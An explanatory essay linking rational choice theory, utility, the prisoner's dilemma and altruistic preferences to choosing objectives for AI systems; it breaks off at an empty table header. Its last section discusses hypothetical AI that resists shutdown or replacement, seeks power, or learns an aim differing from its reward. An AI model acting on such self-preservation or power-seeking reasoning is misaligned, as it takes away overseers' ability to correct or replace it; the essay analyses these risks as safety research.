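# Rational agents, cooperation and the choice of objectives for AI systems

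## Rational choice, reward and the prisoner's dilemma

Rational choice theory, used in economics, philosophy and political science, explains behaviour by assuming that agents choose the available option they most prefer. An agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but doesn't limit their content, so a rational agent may want money, revenge or the well-being of strangers. Economists cite this in reply to critics who say their models portray people as selfish. Designers of artificial agents therefore have to decide which preferences would lead a machine to cooperate with people and with other machines.

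### Preferences and utility

A preference is a comparison between two options. X ≿ Y means that an agent finds X at least as good as Y. If X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X to Y; if both hold, it is indifferent between them. An agent's preference relation consists of all such comparisons over a set of options, and economists require it to meet two conditions.

One condition is completeness, which requires that X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X (or both) for any two options X and Y. Indifference satisfies this condition, but having no view at all violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She has no common basis for comparing the two, which is different from being indifferent between them.

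The other is transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. The usual argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. She enters a shop with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again to exchange C for B, and pays once more to get A back. She now holds the stamp she came in with, is 30 cents poorer, and is ready to go round again. (The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has already paid. A collector who notices what is happening might stop.)

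Economists usually call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and transitive and it chooses what it most prefers. Rationality in this thin sense does not require the agent's aims to be wise or decent.

A utility function represents such preferences with numbers, giving X a higher number than Y exactly when the agent strictly prefers X. Over a finite set of options, one exists whenever the preferences are complete and transitive, according to the Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising utility, though it need not calculate anything. So far only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water represent the same preferences as 50, 49 and 0. When the options are gambles, the gaps between the numbers matter too, because the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the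 possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Nineteenth-century economists often took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. In modern usage it only represents preferences, so a utility function can depend on what happens to other people.

### Homo economicus and Homo reciprocans

The rational agent's reputation for selfishness goes back to how readers understood John Stuart Mill. In an essay of 1836, later collected in *Essays on some unsettled Questions*, Mill proposed that political economy should treat people as if they were occupied solely with acquiring and consuming wealth, held back only by their dislike of work and their desire for immediate, expensive pleasures. No economist, he wrote, "was ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted". He compared the simplification to the geometer's line, which has length but no breadth. It was meant to let economists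 study one cause at a time and correct for the others afterwards.

Mill's critics supplied the name. The American economist Francis Amasa Walker wrote of "the economic man" in 1874, in a review which mildly complained that Mill had not kept to his own definition. Four years later the French Catholic economist Claudio Jannet, probably the first to use the Latin form, wrote that this *homo economicus* was like Rousseau's natural man and had never existed. Some critics also made the figure selfish, which Mill had not done, since a person can pursue wealth for the sake of his children. According to Persky (1995), in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, the early critics attacked a money-obsessed figure, while Mill's own also desired leisure, luxury and sexual relations. Economists later adopted the critics' name. By 1900 Vilfredo Pareto had removed any particular motive from the definition, so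 that even an ascetic who prefers ten strokes of the whip to a good dinner could qualify, provided he chose consistently. The term has been ambiguous ever since. Strictly, *Homo economicus* is a model of a rational agent, but in most applications economists also assume that he cares only about his own material payoff, meaning what he receives in money, points or task success, leaving aside any concern for others.

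Homo reciprocans, a rival model, is an agent that rewards kindness and punishes unkindness, even when it will never recover what it loses by doing so. For example, a shopkeeper might lose a sale rather than accept an insulting offer. This can be rational, because the shopkeeper may have consistent preferences and rank refusing the offer above profiting from it. Gintis (2005) describes a body of experimental research whose models keep rational decision theory and give agents other-regarding preferences, meaning that the agents care intrinsically about others' payoffs or conduct.

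### The prisoner's dilemma

An agent's goals matter most for cooperation when its result depends on what others do. Game theory studies such situations, and its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker then made up a story about two prisoners to explain it to Stanford psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor separately offers each prisoner freedom in return for a confession that convicts the other. The prisoners serve moderate sentences if both confess and token ones if both stay silent.

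A small table of points can show the same structure. Two players, A and B, play once, and each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's points first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A wants as many points for itself as possible. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. This holds even if A is unsure what B will do. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* points from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* from defecting. The difference is 1 + *p*, which is always positive and grows as B becomes more likely to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect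 and get 1 point each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

A best reply is a choice that does at least as well for a player as any other, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone is playing a best reply, so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting. If only one player defects, the other could go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0.

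Any payoffs ranked in the same order produce the same dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes this condition as *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the temptation to defect alone (here 5), *R* the reward for mutual cooperation (3), *P* the punishment for mutual defection (1) and *S* the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator (0). Many researchers also require that 2*R* > *T* + *S*. Here 6 exceeds 5, so mutual cooperation gives the two players their highest combined score, and they could not do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With more players, the same pattern is called a social dilemma: each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

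### Points and utilities

The argument that both players will defect assumes that each cares only about its own points. The numbers in the table are material payoffs, and they are utilities only if that assumption holds. Good versions of the prison story include a premise of this kind. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma, both prisoners care much more about their own freedom than about their accomplice's welfare. If the story left this out, the prison terms would not determine what a rational prisoner will do.

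In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) uses this distinction to criticize laboratory research. He separates the game protocol (who can do what, and who then receives how much) from the game proper, which also includes the players' preferences. In his example, a proposer can offer to split a sum equally or to keep 90% of it, and the responder can reject the unequal split, leaving both with nothing. Early experimenters assumed that a responder would prefer 10% to nothing. When responders refused small shares, some researchers concluded that people violate game theory's equilibrium predictions. Weibull replies that the experiments tested several assumptions at once, and that the one about preferences was wrong. A responder who ranks the equal split first, no money for anyone second and the 10% share last acts rationally in refusing the 10%. He adds that preferences may depend on how an outcome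 came about; for example, a person may not want money that someone stole.

The same caution applies to the prisoner's dilemma. *Prisoner's dilemma*, a teaching page from the University of British Columbia, records a round with the same points as the table above, in which 15 of 28 players (53.6%) cooperated. The accompanying comment calls defection "the rational move" because it always brings more points, but that is true only of players who want nothing but their own points. A small game for points is weak evidence about motives. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) report three experiments with 1,993 participants, who played for money. They explicitly make no claim about how the payoffs relate to utility. If the participants had been maximising their own earnings, all of them would have defected whatever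 the exact amounts. Instead many cooperated, and cooperation rose as mutual cooperation became more lucrative relative to mutual defection. A preference for high joint earnings would produce that pattern, but so might other motives, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

A change of preferences can turn the same points into a different game. For example, two players might both be ashamed to exploit a cooperator, and so prefer mutual cooperation to defecting alone, while still hating to be exploited. Each would then do best to cooperate if the other cooperates, but would still do best to defect if the other defects. This game has two Nash equilibria in which each player settles on a single move. In one both cooperate, and in the other both defect, which is worse for both. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

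If the numbers are already utilities, however, they include any concern a player has for others, and a rational player defects. This can happen even when neither player is selfish. Two hospital directors who seek no personal gain, and who each care only about their own patients, can face the table above with patients treated in place of points. Unselfishness helps only if it changes how each player ranks the four outcomes.

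### Reward

Designers of artificial agents can try to change that ranking directly. One of their main tools is reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and observes what follows. The state is the agent's representation of its situation, and the policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of these numbers. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the state might be the partner's last move, the action the choice to cooperate or defect, and the reward the points earned in the round. One possible policy is to copy the partner's last move. Developers also train language models this way, using rewards from automatic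 checks of an answer or from a second model that predicts human judgements.

Designers often make later rewards count for less. The discounted return from a sequence of rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂, … is *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1. If *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

On paper, reward looks much like utility, and Murphy introduces the agent's goal under the heading "Maximum expected utility principle". The return corresponds to the utility of a whole course of events, and each reward contributes part of it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when the correspondence is exact. It starts from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and allows for chance. Four standard conditions, including completeness and transitivity, guarantee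 a utility for each history. The fifth condition is that adding the same step to the start of two histories may change the strength of the preference between them only by multiplying it by a discount factor for that step. This lets the designer break the utility into rewards that depend only on the latest step. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

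These conditions limit what a designer can ask for. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws attention to one cost, which is that a reward function has no room for goals that resist comparison or a common scale. Someone who feels about safety and speed as the undecided person felt about the pyramids and the panda must still fix a rate of exchange between them, or else state the objective in some form other than a reward. (An objective is whatever a designer builds or trains a system to pursue, and a written text can state one too.)

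An economist also begins with an agent's preferences and looks for numbers to represent them, whereas a designer expresses her own preferences as numbers and trains a separate system on them. Bowling and colleagues treat the designer's situation as a distinct case because she holds the preferences but the system does the maximising. Their mathematics does not settle whether the trained system ends up with the designer's preferences.

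For the game in the table, a designer might use each agent's own points as its reward. The agent then faces the same problem as a selfish Homo economicus, and in a single round the policy with the highest expected reward is to defect. The method would work equally well with any other assignment of numbers to the four outcomes.

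## The argument that rationality leaves preferences open

Economists who defend rational-agent models against the charge of selfishness often do so in a sentence or two. Written out, the defence has three premises:

1. Rationality requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent.
2. Consistency does not settle what those preferences are about.
3. Some consistent preferences make cooperation a best reply in a social dilemma.

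If all three are true, a rational agent can cooperate in a social dilemma, so rational-agent models are compatible with cooperation.

One example is enough to establish the last premise. Suppose that A wants the combined score in the prisoner's dilemma to be as high as possible. The players get 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. A therefore does better by cooperating, whether B cooperates (6 against 5) or defects (5 against 2). A's ranking of the outcomes is complete and transitive, so A is rational in the economists' thin sense even while cooperating. The other premises are more contentious, and some critics doubt that the conclusion matters even if it is true.

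### Hume, Robbins and Becker

Philosophers usually trace the idea that reason has no authority over ends to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but that reason alone cannot make them want anything. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He said the same of an extremely altruistic preference, choosing his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort. Hume was more permissive than modern economists. He thought it was not contrary to reason even to prefer what one recognises as the lesser good, and he proposed nothing like the conditions of completeness and transitivity.

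The British economist Lionel Robbins built a similar view into his definition of economics. In a 1932 essay he described it as the study of how people use scarce means, which have alternative uses, to pursue their ends. He treated the ends as given. The people in his theory could be egoists, altruists, ascetics or sensualists, though he thought most would be a mixture. Cowen (2001) writes in *How Do Economists Think About Rationality?* that philosophers still commonly see economics this way, as a "Humean ends-means logic". He thinks this picture is too simple, because economists in different fields mean different things by rationality.

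From the 1970s Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, used altruistic preferences in models of the family. His best-known result, the "rotten kid theorem", is that one altruist can make a selfish relative behave well. Suppose a parent has $80 and a selfish child has $20, and the parent cares about both of them enough to share the family's money equally. Each ends up with $50. Now suppose the child could gain $10 by doing something that costs the parent $30. The family would have $80 left and each would get $40, so the child would be worse off. A child who foresees this behaves well without caring about the parent. The result depends on more than rationality, because the parent must act last and must still be willing to give after the child has misbehaved.

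### Gintis and the representation theorem

By 2005, when Gintis took up the argument, experimenters had observed for two decades that people give money away in laboratory games. Many earlier researchers had attributed this to faulty reasoning. Gintis argued that the experiments refute two assumptions economists had added to the theory of rational choice, but not the theory itself. The assumptions are that rational agents care only about themselves and that third parties, such as courts, enforce contracts at no cost. He thought it should be "completely obvious to economists" that rational agents need not be selfish, but they called generous behaviour irrational so often that he set the point out formally. He also disliked the word "rational" because it suggests deliberation, while biologists apply the same model successfully to fruit flies and spiders.

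Gintis relies on the fact that a utility function can represent any complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options. Economists call this a representation theorem. The proof gives each option a score equal to the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything Y is at least as good as, so X scores no lower than Y. If X is strictly better, it scores higher, because X counts toward its own score but not toward Y's. Completeness ensures that every pair of options falls under one of these cases.

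Nothing in the proof depends on what the options are, which is why the premise that consistency leaves content open is secure. The prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes, and an agent who is never indifferent could rank them in 24 ways. All 24 rankings have a utility function. In six of them cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and in another six defecting is. In the remaining 12, the best choice depends on what the other player does. (These are counts of logical possibilities, of course, and say nothing about how common each ranking is.)

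Gintis proposes adding several motives found in experiments to the self-regarding ones in the standard model. They include a willingness to cooperate and to punish those who don't, a dislike of unequal outcomes, and a bias towards people who resemble oneself. He also concedes that preferences need only be consistent over "the appropriate choice space", which researchers have to discover. For example, people who appear inconsistent about their total wealth may be consistent about gains and losses from their current wealth.

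### An experiment on consistent giving

The theorem leaves open whether generous people have consistent preferences. They might give on impulse, in a way that no utility function could describe. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) tested this with 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student, under eight different budgets in most sessions and eleven in the last. A token might be worth three points if kept and one if given away, or the reverse. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid both students ten cents a point.

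Varying the exchange rate changed the price of giving, so the researchers could check students' choices for consistency as economists check purchases. Two of the budgets, for example, each offered 60 tokens. When giving was expensive, a token was worth 2 points if kept and 1 if passed on. When giving was cheap, these values were reversed. The table shows what four hypothetical students might choose, with their own points listed first.

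| Student | Giving is expensive | Giving is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only her own points | 120, 0 | 60, 0 |
| Wants equal points | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| Wants the highest total | 120, 0 | 0, 120 |
| Inconsistent | 20, 50 | 50, 20 |

The last student's choices look odd because she gives more when each point she gives takes more of her own. They are also inconsistent if she prefers each person to have more points, other things being equal. When giving a point took two of her own, she chose (20, 50), although she could have had (50, 35) by keeping 25 tokens. When it took only half a point, she chose (50, 20), although she could have had (35, 50) by keeping 35 tokens. Since she prefers more points for each person, she must prefer (50, 35) to (50, 20), and (35, 50) to (20, 50). Her choices then imply that (20, 50) is at least as good as (50, 35), which is better than (50, 20), which is at least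 as good as (35, 50), which is better than (20, 50). This would make (20, 50) better than itself, so no utility function can represent her preferences.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out all such circles. Under GARP, if a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she finds one option at least as good as another, she must never choose the second when she could have had the first with part of her budget left over. With budgets of this kind, a person's choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

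Forty students (22.7%) kept everything every time. The other 77.3% gave something away at least once, a share Gintis rounds to 75%. More than 98% of the students chose consistently if small errors are ignored. Eighteen students broke at least one of the consistency axioms, but for 14 of them the tiniest change in a choice would have removed the violation, and the researchers counted only three students' violations as serious. The test was reasonably demanding. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who divided the tokens at random, 78% of them failed on eight budgets and 95% on 11. Real people can also fail such tests. Andreoni and Miller cite an earlier pair of experiments, with goods ranging from Coca-Cola to video games, in which 95% of subjects violated GARP.

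The students were consistent in different ways. Twenty-five always equalised the payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whichever person would get more points from them. Most of the others came close to one of these patterns or to pure selfishness. The students also gave more when the price of giving was lower. With 40 tokens to divide, they passed on an average of 8 when each token was worth three points to them and one to the recipient, and 12.8 when those values were reversed. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the experiment and its influence, Eckel (2021) credits it with establishing that people respond to the price of giving much as they do to the price of goods.

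Some of the consistent preferences were unkind. In the last session, 34 students were also given fixed divisions of tokens between themselves and another person, and chose how much each token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. Lowering the value cost both people money. Eight students did so at least once, mostly when the other person would get much more than they would. Gintis writes that the choices "generally" passed the consistency test even here, but this overstates the result, since Andreoni and Miller could fit a standard utility function to only four of the eight.

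Still, the main result is good evidence that many people's generosity is consistent enough to count as rational. The subjects were students who made anonymous decisions about small sums, and nobody could retaliate. They made all their decisions in a single sitting, so the result doesn't show whether the same people would be consistent from one month to the next.

### Sen on acting against preference

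The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the premise about what rationality requires. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished two ways in which people respond to others. The first is sympathy, in which another person's welfare affects one's own. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) quotes his example of someone made sick by the knowledge that others are being tortured. Sen considered acting on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since relieving the other person's pain also relieves yours. The second is commitment. You might feel no worse for knowing about the torture, but think it wrong and be prepared to do something to stop it. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* quotes a definition under which a committed person may choose an act while believing that an available alternative would leave her better off.

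Commitment is a problem for a theory in which rational agents always do what they most prefer. Suppose that A has promised to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. She expects B to cooperate, so she would get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. She would enjoy 5 points more and would feel no guilt about defecting, but she cooperates because she promised. It seems equally strange to call her irrational and to say that she did what she preferred.

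An economist can answer that A did prefer to keep her promise. If "preference" means A's ranking of the options after considering everything, including her promises, then her choice fits the theory. Sen anticipated this answer and complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe her interests, her welfare, her view of what she ought to do and her actual choices. A person with no use for the differences between these, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". He wanted to replace the single ordering with a richer structure that includes meta-rankings, which are rankings of preference orderings themselves. For example, a smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke ranks a non-smoker's preferences above her own.

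The economist's answer saves the premise by letting preference cover every consideration that could move a person to act. But then we can no longer tell from A's preference to cooperate whether cooperating was good for her or why she did it. Peacock argues that a choice is a commitment because of the reason for it, not because of its effect on the chooser's welfare. The same act could come from sympathy in one person and commitment in another, and a preference ordering over acts would not distinguish the two.

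Sen later took the point further in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005). He credits Becker with broadening the content of self-interest, but objects that Becker still treated rationality as nothing more than the pursuit of it. Sen argues that a person can also have good reason to follow rules that go beyond her own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. This is consistent with the conclusion that rational agents can cooperate. If anything, it gives them another way to do so, though the economists' model doesn't describe it very well.

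Another of Sen's examples concerns consistency itself. A guest offered the last apple in a bowl politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. This looks inconsistent, because adding a second apple should not make the guest prefer an apple to nothing, yet the guest is only following good manners. We can remove the apparent inconsistency by describing the options more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" count as different options. But if we may redescribe the options whenever somebody seems inconsistent, it is hard to see how anyone could ever fail a test of consistency.

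### A theory that fits anything

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson has made this his main complaint for more than a decade. In *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, Hodgson (2012) distinguishes the claim that people maximise their material payoffs from the claim that they maximise utility. Experiments have refuted the first claim, but he argues that no experiment could refute the second, because nobody can observe utility and a theorist can always add something to it. If someone takes $4 when $5 was on offer, the theorist can say that perhaps she enjoys losing. The same reasoning would explain even the stamp collector who pays to trade her way back to the stamp she started with. The original stamp and the one she bought back differ at least in timing, so she may value them differently.

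Hodgson writes utility as *U* = *f*(*X*, *E*), where *X* is what a person gets and *E* is everything about her circumstances. Even if *f* stays fixed, *E* always changes at least slightly, so a defender of the theory can attribute any apparent reversal of preference to *E*. Hodgson rejects some critics' claim that this makes the theory a tautology. It could be false, because people might not be maximising anything, but he argues that no evidence could show this.

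In *A Trojan Horse for Sociology?*, Hodgson (2015) accepts that generous behaviour is compatible with rational choice but objects that this compatibility explains nothing. He quotes Gintis and his co-author Dirk Helbing conceding that the model "expresses but does not explain" preferences. Hodgson (2025) restates the case in *Altruism and morality*, an essay on Gintis's work. He writes that a theory which fits bacteria and robots as easily as people can explain little about human motives, and that policymakers who don't know those motives lack information they need.

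Other critics argue that the evidence contradicts the hypothesis that people maximise expected utility. Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, says that probably no other working assumption in any discipline is "so thoroughly discredited on empirical grounds". She points out that people misjudge probabilities and order their preferences inconsistently. This criticism seems to conflict with Hodgson's claim that evidence can't refute the theory.

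According to Cowen, economists typically treat rationality as a tautology when no risk is involved, redescribing any awkward choice until it fits. When outcomes are uncertain, they usually treat expected utility theory as a hypothesis that can fail, and many admit that parts of it have. One of its axioms implies that an extra 1% chance of a prize is worth the same whether it takes you from 0% to 1% or from 50% to 51%. Many people value it more when it gives them their first hope of winning, or when it makes winning certain and they can stop worrying. A theorist could rescue the axiom by counting hope and worry as part of the prize. Economists mostly refuse, because the prizes would then change with the probabilities and the theory would become unusable. So Hodgson is right that theorists can always rescue the theory by redescribing choices, but they don't always do so.

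A claim more specific than "people have some utility function" can be shown to be false. Andreoni and Miller made such a claim. They sorted their students into types, gave each type a utility function from a single family of formulas, and estimated the parameters where the fit was loose. They then used the same functions, unchanged, to predict behaviour in other experiments. The functions implied that between 6% and 22% of choices would be cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma that Andreoni and Miller had run earlier, with partners who changed every round. The actual figure was 20%. The range is wide, but a figure of 60% would have counted against the functions.

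The predictions did less well in public goods games, where players decide how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone. They roughly matched first-round contributions but were too high for the last round. Andreoni and Miller left out two well-known experiments with stricter anonymity, in which people gave away 9% and 15% of their money. Their own students gave 23% when a token was worth the same to both people. A function of the two payoffs alone can't easily explain that gap.

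One could add anonymity to the utility function, which is the kind of move Hodgson describes. Andreoni and Miller allow such additions, but only if a change of setting shifts preferences systematically. If anonymity reduces giving in one experiment, it should do so in the next. That condition makes the explanation testable, although its predictions still depend largely on the added assumptions, as Hodgson says of Becker's.

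Hodgson separately objects that people who help others only when doing so raises their own utility are still serving themselves. This objection succeeds against models in which people give for a "warm glow", but not against the thin theory, in which an option can have a higher utility for a person without benefiting her. Whether people help for the glow is an empirical question. Anderson describes a series of experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson in which strangers helped even when the design ruled out motives such as avoiding guilt or winning approval.

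### Possibility and prediction

Hodgson's charge of emptiness is strongest when economists use the argument to explain why people cooperate. The conclusion is only that rational agents can cooperate, not that they will or are even likely to. Consistency is just as compatible with the selfishness of the 40 students who kept everything and the jealousy of those who paid to make someone else poorer.

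Even a complete description of what people want may not be enough to predict what they do. Gintis discusses a game in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins $10. All the players clearly want to win, and if they all reasoned the problem through and expected the others to do the same, they would all pick zero. But in the experiment he cites, 44% of players reasoned only one step ahead, 37% reasoned two steps, and fewer than 4% went further, so a player who picked zero would probably lose.

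How selfishly people act also depends on the rules they interact under. Gintis reports that in anonymous markets where contracts cover everything and outsiders enforce them, people behave much like the selfish agents in textbooks. When a contract leaves something open, such as how hard an employee will work, many employers offer more than they have to, and many workers respond with extra effort.

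## What the argument does and does not license for machines

An economist who fits the wrong utility function to someone's behaviour has misdescribed that person and can try a different function. A designer starts with an objective and hopes it will produce the behaviour she wants, and if she makes a mistake she may have built a machine that harms people.

Even if a rational agent can want anything, as the economists argue, it does not follow that a designer can build one that wants to cooperate. She would also need to know whether a very capable machine could have such ends, what she could infer about its behaviour from its having a utility function, and whether training would give it the ends she chose.

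### Orthogonality

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and goals as independent axes. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine highly skilled in these ways might, for example, have the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

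The thesis resembles the economists' premise that consistency leaves the content of preferences open, but it concerns ability, and no representation theorem proves it. The usual argument for it is based on how planners work. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, a program that predicts B's move well could use the prediction to raise its own points or the combined score.

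Bostrom's "more or less" leaves room for exceptions. A very simple system can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a system whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers object more broadly that there are moral truths, and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. If so, a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means something narrower, skill at finding means to ends. A machine could have enough of this skill to be very powerful and still lack whatever moral understanding requires.

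The thesis allows for a brilliant machine that cooperates and for one that is indifferent to everyone. How likely each one is depends on how people build machines. For example, a language model trained on human writing may pick up human concerns more easily than an overriding goal of making paperclips.

### Instrumental convergence

Someone who doesn't know a machine's final goal can still guess some of the means it will use. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions, because it can't win games while it is off. He argued that it would also try to acquire resources and to stop people from altering its goals. Bostrom generalised this into what he called instrumental convergence, the idea that very different agents are likely to pursue some of the same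 intermediate aims because those aims help with many final goals.

Suppose a machine can either let its operators shut it down or stay on and bring about one of three other outcomes. Shutdown comes first in six of the 24 possible rankings without ties, so a machine that gets what it most prefers will stay on in the other 18. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, it will stay on in 99% of the rankings. The designer could choose a ranking that puts shutdown first, but then the machine would switch itself off at the first opportunity. She presumably wants a machine that shuts down when asked and otherwise does its work, which requires a more complicated objective.

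Alex Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) for idealised decision problems with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows its current state. If the problem has certain symmetries, so that one choice leaves open everything another does and more, the choice that leaves more open is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if the values of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting functions favour keeping the options open.

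Turner and his co-authors pointed out that agents in real tasks can rarely observe everything and that trained systems are rarely optimal, and they did not claim to have proved that advanced AI would seek power. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) cites their work as empirical evidence that reinforcement learning systems develop power-seeking behaviour, but the work consists of theorems about optimal policies. The theorems also give every shuffled reward function the same weight, while designers do not pick reward functions at random.

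Giving the machine concern for others does not remove the problem. Suppose a machine in the prisoner's dilemma is designed to maximize the combined score, and its partner always cooperates. If the operators replace it with a system that defects, the combined score will fall from 6 to 5, so the machine has a reason to prevent the replacement. Its prediction about the score would be correct, but the operators might have information it lacks.

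However, some of the means that serve many ends are cooperative. A machine that depends on people for electricity or information will get more if they trust it. Bostrom noted that an agent might even make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, because they might otherwise refuse to deal with it. But a machine that could take what it wanted would have much less reason to cooperate. A designer who wants a machine to cooperate with parties it doesn't need has to make cooperation one of its ends.

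### What having a utility function implies

The argument from instrumental convergence is about machines that pursue goals. The money pump gives one reason to expect such machines. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* that agents will waste resources, like the stamp collector who traded in a circle, unless they act as if maximising expected utility. Highly competent agents should therefore look like maximisers. People often call the results behind this argument coherence theorems.

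Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018) that looking like a maximiser implies nothing about behaviour. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot twitches at every moment, and 0 to every other history. Yet nobody would worry about this robot acquiring resources.

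The same construction works for any fixed rule. A player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might cooperate in rounds 2, 3, 5 and 7 and defect in all others. This maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories with that pattern and 0 to all others. The designer could turn this into a reward function by giving a point for each move that fits the pattern. Hodgson's complaint that utility theory can accommodate any behaviour is hard to reject, since Shah shows how to construct the utility function.

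Shah did not conclude that future machines will lack goals. People may well build goal-directed machines because such machines are useful, but that is a prediction about engineers and their customers, and it does not follow from the theorems.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that none of these theorems establishes that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than it could have had. He objects to their reliance on completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose that a collector can't compare stamp A with stamp B, though she prefers a clean copy of A to a creased one. She might swap the clean A for B, and then B for the creased A, and end up worse off. But she can prevent this by never taking an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up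 the clean A, she would refuse the creased one, and she still wouldn't need to compare A with B.

John Wentworth and David Lorell defended something closer to the original claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). An agent with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. The members could often all expect to do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes waive its veto, and a committee with enough such agreements will act as though its preferences were complete. On this view, a capable agent may be under some pressure to complete its preferences, even if nobody can exploit it for having incomplete ones.

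The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal to train agents that lack any preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they would not give anything up to influence the timing. If competent agents tend to complete their preferences, this lack of preference might not last.

The claim that a machine maximises utility has content only if something limits the utility function. We might require the function to depend only on the points the players end up with, which rules out a special preference for rounds 2, 3, 5 and 7. We might also hold the function fixed while the circumstances change, as Andreoni and Miller did. Suppose we think a machine cooperates with a cooperative partner because it wants the highest combined score. If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 5 to 7, a lone defection yields 7 points in total while mutual cooperation still yields 6, so the machine should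 switch to defecting. If it kept cooperating, we would have the wrong function.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, includes this kind of test in its definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The twitching robot fails the test because it would keep twitching regardless of the effect.

### The reward given and the aim acquired

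The test also helps with the designer's remaining problem of finding out what her training has produced. Suppose she rewards a system with the combined score, using the original points and a partner that always cooperates, and the system learns to cooperate every time. The table lists three things it might have learned and what each would lead it to do with the same partner in new conditions. The "grader" in the table is whatever process assigns the reward.

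| What the system learned | Original points | Lone defector gets 7 | Original points, but it believes the grader now counts only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
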